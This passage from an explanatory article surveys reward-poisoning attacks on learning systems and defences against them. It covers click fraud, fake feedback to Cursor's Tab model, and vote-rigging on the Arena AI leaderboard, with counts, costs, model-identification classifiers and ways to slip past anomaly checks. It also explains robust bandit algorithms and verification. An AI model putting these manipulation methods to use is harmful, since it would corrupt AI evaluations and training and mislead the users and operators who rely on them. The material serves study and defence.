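Like a contextual bandit, Cursor's Tab model gets a reaction only to the suggestion it makes. RLinf's developers said this is why they did not use a popular training method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

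A language model, however, chooses among all the texts it could write rather than from a fixed list of arms, and it will rarely produce exactly the same long answer twice. There is no average reward for each text and no UCB bonus to shrink, so Jun and colleagues' formulas for how much an attacker must change the rewards in total do not apply.

In a basic bandit, a fake click on one ad changes only that ad's record. Training a language model on a thumbs-up changes the model's weights, which also changes its answers to similar prompts. An attacker's ratings of answers to odd prompts could therefore affect answers to ordinary questions. This helps an attacker who wants a broad effect, but makes the result harder to predict.

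Cursor updates its models in batches, so it has time to inspect the data. Its Tab model also trains on reactions to the current version, as its training method requires. Later versions therefore do not train on an old fake acceptance again, although its effect on the weights can last until new reactions reverse it.

Suppression may last longer than promotion, as with ads. If fake acceptances teach Tab to show a bad suggestion, honest programmers will see it and reject it, and later updates will make Tab show it less often. But honest programmers have little chance to accept a good suggestion once fake rejections have taught Tab not to show it. With Jain's example rewards, suppressing a suggestion that 40% of users accept would require fake rejections in just over 37.5% of its showings. Nobody appears to have tested this on a live system.

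### Can a voter tell which model answered?

A Cursor user knows which product made the suggestion, but Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website that ranks AI models by public vote, tries to hide which model wrote each answer. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote.

Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score ξ such that

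probability that voters prefer A to B = e^ξ(A) / (e^ξ(A) + e^ξ(B))

An attacker who wants to promote model A has to recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is easy. Asking "Who are you?" identified the model or its maker more than 90% of the time, but Arena discards votes when an answer reveals a name. The researchers instead collected 50 answers from each of 22 models to the same prompt, counted the words in them, and trained a simple classifier to pick out the target. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most models. Prompts about mathematics or in languages other than English worked especially well because the models' answers to them differ more.

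Word counts work less well on newer models and unfamiliar prompts. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) tested a word-count classifier on prompts from real Arena users. It correctly picked out which of two answers came from the target model 71% of the time for GPT-4o, 85% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cho and Kim also trained a small language model to do the same job, using imitations of the target's style as difficult training examples. It was right 91%, 95% and 100% of the time for the same three models. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) reports that image generators leave recognisable traces too.

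Hiding a model's name therefore does not reliably stop an attacker from identifying the arm. Identifying it is even easier for an attacker who develops the target model, because they can log its answers or add a hidden watermark.

### How many votes move a ranking?

Huang and colleagues simulated the attack on about 1.7 million real votes. Their attacker recognises the target model 95% of the time, votes for it whenever it seems to appear, and otherwise does not vote. The site picks the models, so the attacker has to submit many prompts for each useful vote.

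| Change in the target's rank | Votes cast | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the battles Huang and colleagues' attacker skips, those without the target model. It works because Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another. If the target ranks just below model B, a vote for a weak model against B lowers B's score and can move the target above B. The attacker has to recognise every model but wastes hardly any prompts.

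Min and colleagues found that hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank. They count a vote for every battle, so their figure should be compared with the thousands of prompts in the table rather than the number of votes. Larger improvements took more votes. With 20,000 new votes, an attacker who voted in every battle raised the target model by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. Voting in every battle still raised the target five or six places when it never appeared.

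This is another example of suppression, which also helped the attacker in Cho and Kim's simulations. Voting against competitors as well as for the target cut the number of prompts by about 70%.

Some positions in the ranking are very fragile. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM could change first place by removing 2 of 57,477 votes. In both votes, the leading model had lost to one ranked below 40th. Removing them was enough because the top two models were almost tied, and an unexpected loss to a weak model moves the scores more than an expected result does. An outsider can't delete votes, so this doesn't show that adding two fake votes would change first place. The same team's *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found similar fragility in rankings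 for vision, web design and search.

### Attacks that do not need the model's name

The newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), describes a way to raise a model's rank without recognising its answers. The attacker asks questions that the model is unusually good at and votes honestly for the better answer. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added battles with prompts in Hungarian. Some models moved after as few as 500 added battles.

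The attacker changes the mix of questions. Every vote still reflects a real preference, so a search for false votes would find nothing. As in the observation-free attacks on bandit algorithms, the attacker relies on prior knowledge instead of observing the arm. Here, the attacker must know which kinds of questions the target answers well.

Fleisig and colleagues also simulated adding ten copies of another model that the target beats more reliably than the target's rivals do. This moved models up by as much as 15 places, and combining the copies with chosen prompts moved them up by as much as 45. Ordinary voters can't add models, but a developer might. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* restricts the public ranking to developers' own generally available models, which should make ten copies hard to list.

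These simulations used about 100,000 votes and 55 models. Moving a model up two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes, or under 2% of the total. Arena's main text ranking now has more than 5 million votes, and Fleisig and colleagues found that the manipulation needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. At the same percentage, moving a model up two or three places there could take up to 100,000 votes. Smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, remain easier targets. The researchers did not try this on the live site, for ethical reasons.

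### Does Arena choose its models like a bandit?

Arena's choice of models depends much less on votes than a bandit algorithm's choice of arms depends on rewards. Under its current policy, each public model usually has an equal chance of appearing, though Arena adjusts the chances to protect the ranking's integrity and improve users' experience. The score calculation corrects for unequal chances. In a 2025 reply to critics, Arena said that it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience, so votes have somewhat influenced which models it showed later. But Jun and colleagues' definition of a successful attack does not fit Arena, because the site does not try to settle on one model.

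The attacker wants the rank itself, because a high place attracts customers and publicity, and people also bet on the ranking. Struct's *will mistral ai have the top ai model on december 31* lists a contract that paid out according to which company led the ranking at the end of 2025, with $447,000 in trading on Mistral's chances alone. A trader could profit from a change that lasted only until the ranking was checked to settle the contract.

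Huang and colleagues estimated that with no defences, the attack would cost about $440, mostly to train the classifier. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users. After the researchers reported the problem in August 2024, Arena worked with them on further measures, including logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. Phone-verified accounts are cheap, so how much a login requirement adds to the attack's cost depends on how many votes each account can cast.

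The researchers also proposed rejecting repeated prompts or giving them less weight, which would force the attacker to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. Moving from fifth place to fourth takes 18,000 prompts, so it would cost nearly $40,000. Cho and Kim's approach weakens this defence because their classifier works on prompts it was not trained on.

Checks for unusual voting have a similar problem. Min and colleagues tested a check that compares a user's votes with those of normal users. An attacker who voted normally in about 20% of battles cut the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.

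Arena's operators said in Huang and colleagues' paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking in this way. This is some evidence that there had been none, because the operators can see accounts, addresses and timing that outside researchers cannot. But the statement dates from early 2025, and the operators could have missed an attacker who mixed in enough normal votes.

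## Which defences take away which power?

The power to enter any reward value is the easiest of the five for an operator to remove. If the reward join accepts only 0 or 1 for a click, an attacker with fake visitors needs 1,501 non-clicks to match the effect a single record of −30 would have had.

The limit has to be close to what a genuine user can produce. A shop that sells everything for $40 can reject any other purchase value, but if it also sells a few $1,000 items, it has to accept $1,000 purchases too. If the learner weights rewards by the recorded probability of the choice, the operator has to check that probability too.

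A range check on each message does little if the system adds up several rewards for one event. Counting only one reward per decision prevents this and uses the event identifier to tie every fake reward to something the learner chose. In the two-ad example with 5% fake traffic, the attacker then needs about 1,300 fake visits instead of 32 fake clicks.

The operator still has to decide which reward to use when two messages conflict. An attacker can time a false message to be the one used, whether the system keeps the first or the last. Either rule therefore works only if the system can also verify who sent each message, for example with a secret key. These checks don't stop an employee who maintains the reward code and can send one valid, correctly signed reward for every decision. Ma and Zhou's attacks show that someone who can rewrite every reward can succeed using only values between 0 and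 1.

### Taking the profit out of false clicks

Some people click on ads to run up an advertiser's bill, whatever the learner does afterwards. Immorlica, Jain and colleagues (2005), in *Click Fraud Resistant Methods for Learning Click-Through Rates*, looked for a way to make this pointless. They studied a service that multiplies each advertiser's bid per click by the ad's estimated click rate and shows the ad with the highest product. For each click, the winner pays

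runner-up's product / winner's estimated click rate

Suppose the runner-up's bid times its estimated click rate is 5 cents per showing, and the winner's estimated click rate is 5%, so the winner pays $1 per click. A fake click on the winner's ad costs the winner $1 now, but it also raises the ad's estimated click rate, which makes later clicks cheaper. Whether the later savings cancel the $1 cost depends on how the service estimates the rate.

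A fake click adds a charge for the advertiser but lowers the price of the next genuine click. These two effects cancel if the estimated click rate depends only on how many showings it takes to get a click. In the simplest version, the estimated rate is 1 divided by the number of showings since the last click, and a click costs 5 cents times that number. If a genuine click comes every 20 showings, each costs $1. If a fraudster clicks halfway through, the fake click costs about 50 cents and the next genuine click also costs about 50 cents. The total is still about $1 because the advertiser pays for each showing once, however many of the clicks are fake.

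Immorlica and colleagues proved that with estimates of this kind, the most that fraud can add to the average payment per showing shrinks to zero over a long run, even if the fraudster knows every future click. The more common method, averaging over a fixed window of recent showings, lacks this guarantee. A fraudster can click on every fake showing for one full window and on none in the next, so many of the fake clicks arrive while the price still reflects the earlier, lower rate. For an ad with a 2% click rate and 5% fake showings, their formula gives an average payment about 13% higher.

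This method protects the advertiser's budget but not the learner's choice of ad. A fake click still raises the estimated click rate, which is what someone promoting that ad wants. The proof also assumes that the same ad wins throughout. Microsoft applied for a patent on the method, *Click fraud resistant learning of click through rate* (Immorlica, Jain and colleagues, 2007), though the application doesn't show that the company used it.

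Paying per action changes the fraudster's return more directly. If advertisers pay a website only when a visitor buys something, a fake click earns the website nothing. The website collects a $4 commission on a $40 order only if someone places the order and pays for it.

A learner that uses confirmed purchases as its reward gets similar protection. In the two-ad example, four extra purchases would put the target ahead, but they would cost $160, compared with about 8 cents for 32 fake clicks. This assumes that the shop's own server confirms the payment and that buyers can't return the goods. The defence works better against outsiders than against the seller of the target product, who gets the money back and loses only fees and delivery costs.

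This protection slows learning. Purchases in the example are a tenth as common as clicks, so the learner needs about ten times as many showings to tell the ads apart. Advertisers who pay per sale also have a reason to hide sales. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that their method would remove this incentive as well. If the price depends on the number of showings since the last reported purchase, hiding one sale makes the next one more expensive.

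### Learners that tolerate some false rewards

Some false records will get past any check, and a robust algorithm limits the damage they do. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the usual way to measure tampering. The corruption budget, C, is the largest change the attacker makes to any arm's reward in each round, summed over all rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each tampered round adds at most 1 to C.

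They start from a simple algorithm that tries all arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its plausible range of averages lies entirely below another's. An attacker can defeat it by tampering with the first few rounds, on the order of log T, because it then drops the best arm and never tries it again. The robust version works as follows:

1. Run about log T copies of the algorithm, called layers.
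2. In each round, pick a layer at random. The chance of picking layer ℓ is 2^−ℓ, and any leftover probability goes to layer 1. Only the chosen layer learns from that round.
3. When a layer drops an arm, drop it from all the faster layers too.
4. If the chosen layer has no arms left, use an arm from the fastest layer that still has one.

Layer 10 runs in about one round in 1,000, so an attacker who tampers with 1,000 rounds reaches it about once. It learns slowly, but it eventually corrects the faster layers. The learner doesn't need to know C. Its expected regret is at most of the order of

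sum over inferior arms of (KC + log T) / Δ(a) × log(KT)

where Δ(a) is the gap between that arm and the best one. The effect of tampering is therefore divided by the gap, which makes the bound very large when arms are close together.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, removed that division with an algorithm called BARBAR, short for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in epochs that grow about fourfold each time. At the end of each epoch, it estimates how far each arm is behind the best one. In the next epoch, it chooses each arm with a probability proportional to 1 divided by the square of that estimate, so an arm with half the gap gets four times as many tries. It never drops an arm, and it calculates averages only from the latest epoch, so old tampering loses its effect. Its regret is at most of the order of

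KC + sum over inferior arms of (log T / Δ(a)) × log(K log T / δ)

where δ is the accepted risk of failure.

The factor K comes from the time BARBAR needs to recover. If an attacker makes the best arm look worthless for a whole epoch, BARBAR starts the next one without any information about the arms and pulls every arm as many times as the best arm alone would have needed. No algorithm can reduce the loss below the order of C, because an attacker who randomly swaps two arms' rewards in the first 2C rounds leaves the learner with no information about which is better.

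These formulas leave out constants, which matter a lot for ads. Suppose one ad has a 5% click rate, nine others have 2%, and δ is 5%. With the paper's constants, BARBAR would choose among the ten ads uniformly at random for about 150 million showings before it began to favour the better one. An operator could use smaller constants, but the proof would no longer apply as written.

### Robust rankings

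Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, studied platforms that rank products while sellers hire click farms. Most customers look at only the top few products, so a false ranking also affects which products get genuine clicks. They showed that algorithms that are optimal without fake users may settle on very poor rankings when fake users are present. Their algorithm for platforms that know the number of fake users allows for extra uncertainty in its estimates. When the number is unknown, they use a layered algorithm, as Lykouris and colleagues do.

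Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, took a different approach, based on medians. Their users read a list from the top and click on the first item they like. To estimate an item's click rate, the learner:

1. divides the item's records at random into groups;
2. takes each group's median, which is 1 if most of its records are clicks and 0 otherwise;
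3. averages the medians;
4. converts that average back into a click rate.

The last step is needed because the median distorts the rate. With groups of three, an item with a 30% click rate has a majority of clicks in only 21.6% of groups, so the learner converts 21.6% back to 30%. False records rarely form a majority in a random group if they make up less than a tenth of the item's records. The learner then adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimate, as UCB does, and shows the items with the highest totals.

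The basic version needs C as an input. The full version runs several copies, each set to a different value of C (0, 1, 2, 4 and so on), and drops those that do worse. Its regret is at most on the order of KC + K log T / Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between an item that belongs on the list and one that does not.

The researchers tested the new method in simulations with 529 pizza restaurants from Yelp, 500 films from MovieLens and 500 artists from the music site LastFM. Each learner showed lists of ten items for 40,000 rounds. The attacker reversed every observed click and non-click from the start of the run, for up to 25% of the rounds. The new method had the lowest regret on Yelp and MovieLens whenever the attacker tampered with at least 5% of rounds. On LastFM, an older layered method did slightly better when the attacker tampered with 20% of rounds or more. In one representative set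 of tests, the new method's regret was 92% lower than the layered method's and 97% lower than that of a version of UCB for ranked lists.

These results are much better than the theory guarantees. With 529 restaurants and 10,000 tampered rounds, KC is about 5.3 million, but a learner can lose at most 40,000 clicks in 40,000 rounds. The attack also favoured the learner, because it stopped no later than a quarter of the way through the run and left the remaining rounds for recovery, whereas a click farm could continue.

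Low click rates would be a more serious problem. With 1,000 records for an item and the smallest grouping constant the proof allows, each group has about nine records. If an ad has a 5% click rate, most of the records in such a group will be clicks only about 3 times in 100,000. In the two-ad example, nearly every group median would be 0 for both ads, so the learner could not tell them apart.

### Does the attacker act before or after the choice?

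In the models of Lykouris and Gupta, the attacker knows the probability that the learner will choose each arm but must decide how to tamper with the rewards before the learner draws one, whereas the 2018 attacker acts after the draw. Zeng and colleagues point out that work on robust algorithms typically assumes the weaker attacker, who must decide before the draw.

Seeing the learner's choice before acting helps an attacker most against arms that the learner rarely picks. Suppose a learner shows a competitor's item in 1% of 100,000 rounds, users click it 5% of the time, and an attacker wants to erase all its clicks. An attacker who sees each choice first has to erase about 50 clicks. One who must commit in advance has to target every round in which the item would be clicked if shown, or about 5,000 rounds. The robust algorithms get much of their protection from choosing at random, and an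 attacker who sees those choices can get around it.

*Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) argues that an attacker who acts later is more realistic, because a malicious user sees a recommendation before responding to it. This timing matters less than it seems for fake visitors, because they can follow a plan made in advance, such as clicking on the target and ignoring everything else. If C counts every fake visit, whatever the visitor is shown, the guarantees of Lykouris and Gupta cover this attack.

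These defences don't protect against an intruder who can change rewards where the system matches them to decisions, and who waits for the rounds that matter. They also don't protect against reviewers who rate items the learner did not choose, unless the operator accepts only rewards tied to one of the learner's decisions.

Some robust algorithms do allow for an attacker who acts after the learner chooses. These include Wang and colleagues' algorithms, mentioned earlier, and the one in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020). Ghaffari and colleagues also assume the tampering happens after the learner has chosen its list, though their simulated attacker picked the rounds in advance. Protecting against this stronger attacker can mean higher regret. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi,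 Xu and colleagues) gives the regret of Bogunovic and colleagues' algorithm as on the order of √T + C log T if the learner knows C, with an added C² term if it does not. Over a million rounds, that added term exceeds the number of rounds once C passes 1,000.

### What 2% fake traffic does to the guarantees

In a real system, C covers the false records that get past the platform's filters, since the learner never uses the ones the filters catch. It also covers innocent disturbances, such as Lykouris and colleagues' example of building work that makes a restaurant less pleasant for a while. An operator can't measure C directly, so algorithms that don't require its value are useful.

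If 2% of a million interactions are fake and reach the learner, and each adds at most 1 to C, then C is at most 20,000. With ten ads, one at 5% and nine at 2%, the parts of the regret bounds that depend on C are as follows, ignoring constants.

| Bound | Term that depends on C | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible for any algorithm | C | 20,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | KC | 200,000 |
| Bogunovic and colleagues, C unknown | C² | 400 million |
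| Lykouris and colleagues | KC log(KT) × sum of 1/Δ(a) | About 970 million |

Showing the best ad every time would earn about 50,000 clicks, and never showing it would lose 30,000 of them. A guarantee of losing no more than 200,000 clicks is therefore useless here. Even an algorithm whose loss had the lowest possible order could lose up to two-thirds of those 30,000 clicks. KC falls below 30,000 only if C is under 3,000, or 0.3% of interactions. The real threshold is much lower, because Gupta and colleagues' proof multiplies KC by a constant in the hundreds.

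The bound is more useful when the arms differ greatly. If the best arm earned 0.5 more per round than each of the others, a loss of 200,000 would mean at most 400,000 poor choices in a million rounds, again ignoring the constant. The learner would choose the best arm in at least 60% of rounds, so the attacker could make it choose the target in at most 40%, not in almost every round as intended.

A robust algorithm also protects better against a short attack than a permanent one. If 2% of interactions are always fake, C grows in proportion to T, and the bound never becomes a small share of the clicks that the learner could lose. But if an attacker sends 20,000 fakes and then stops, C stays at 20,000. Over a billion rounds with the same ten ads, KC is then less than 1% of the 30 million clicks that the learner could lose.

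BARBAR also defeats attacks that make only small total changes to the rewards, at least when the attacker has to commit in advance. To make BARBAR lose a constant share of its reward, such an attacker must change the rewards by a total that grows in proportion to T, whereas growth in proportion to log T is enough against UCB.

### Checking some of the rewards

An operator can take away the power to overwrite rewards by getting some of them through a channel that the attacker doesn't control. Rangi and colleagues assume that the learner can check the true reward in any round it chooses, but that each check uses resources. They prove that on the order of log T checks are enough to bring regret back to order log T, however much the attacker tampers with the other rewards. No algorithm can achieve this with substantially fewer checks.

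A simple method checks every reward while the learner explores. Once the learner is confident which arm is best, it chooses that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards, so changing them has no effect. This suits a shop with stable products better than a news site, where the best story changes within days. A second method, based on UCB, keeps exploring and needs a similar number of checks.

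The number of checks grows as log T divided by the square of the gap, where T is the number of rounds. For the two ads and a million rounds, this is about 15,000 checks, before multiplying by a constant. At $1 per check, the operator would spend at least $15,000 to avoid losing at most 30,000 clicks. Matching purchases to a shop's orders costs far less per check because a computer can do it.

If the operator can make only a fixed number of checks, B, it can't fully recover from an attacker with no budget limit. Rangi and colleagues therefore added checks to BARBAR. Against an attacker who commits in advance, this replaces C in the bound with T/√(B/K), up to logarithms, whenever that is smaller. With ten arms (K), a million rounds (T) and a C of 20,000, the checks improve the bound only when B exceeds 25,000.

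Checks of this kind work against someone who changes a record on its way to the learner. They don't help against a fake visitor if the operator confirms only that the click took place, because the fake visitor did click. The operator then has to establish whether the visitor was a real customer, which is much harder.

### Reacting less sharply

A learner can also respond less strongly to the rewards it sees, so that an attack requires more manipulation. Zuo presents two simple defences of this type, called smoothed responses, and proves that they can bring the learner's total reward as close as desired to what the best arm would earn. But if the total stays any fixed percentage below that, regret still grows in proportion to T.

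Constant exploration loses some clicks, but it also forces an attacker to keep erasing the competitor's clicks. Suppose the ad server picks one of the two ads at random in 10% of a million rounds. These random picks show the target about 50,000 times, which loses about 1,500 clicks, or 3% of what the competitor would have earned if shown in every round. They also show the competitor about 50,000 times, however low its recorded click rate is. To keep that rate below 2%, an attacker has to erase about 1,500 of the 2,500 clicks from those showings.

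If the server explores in only 1% of rounds, it loses about 150 clicks, and the attacker has to erase only about 150. In this example, the operator loses one click for every click the attacker has to erase.
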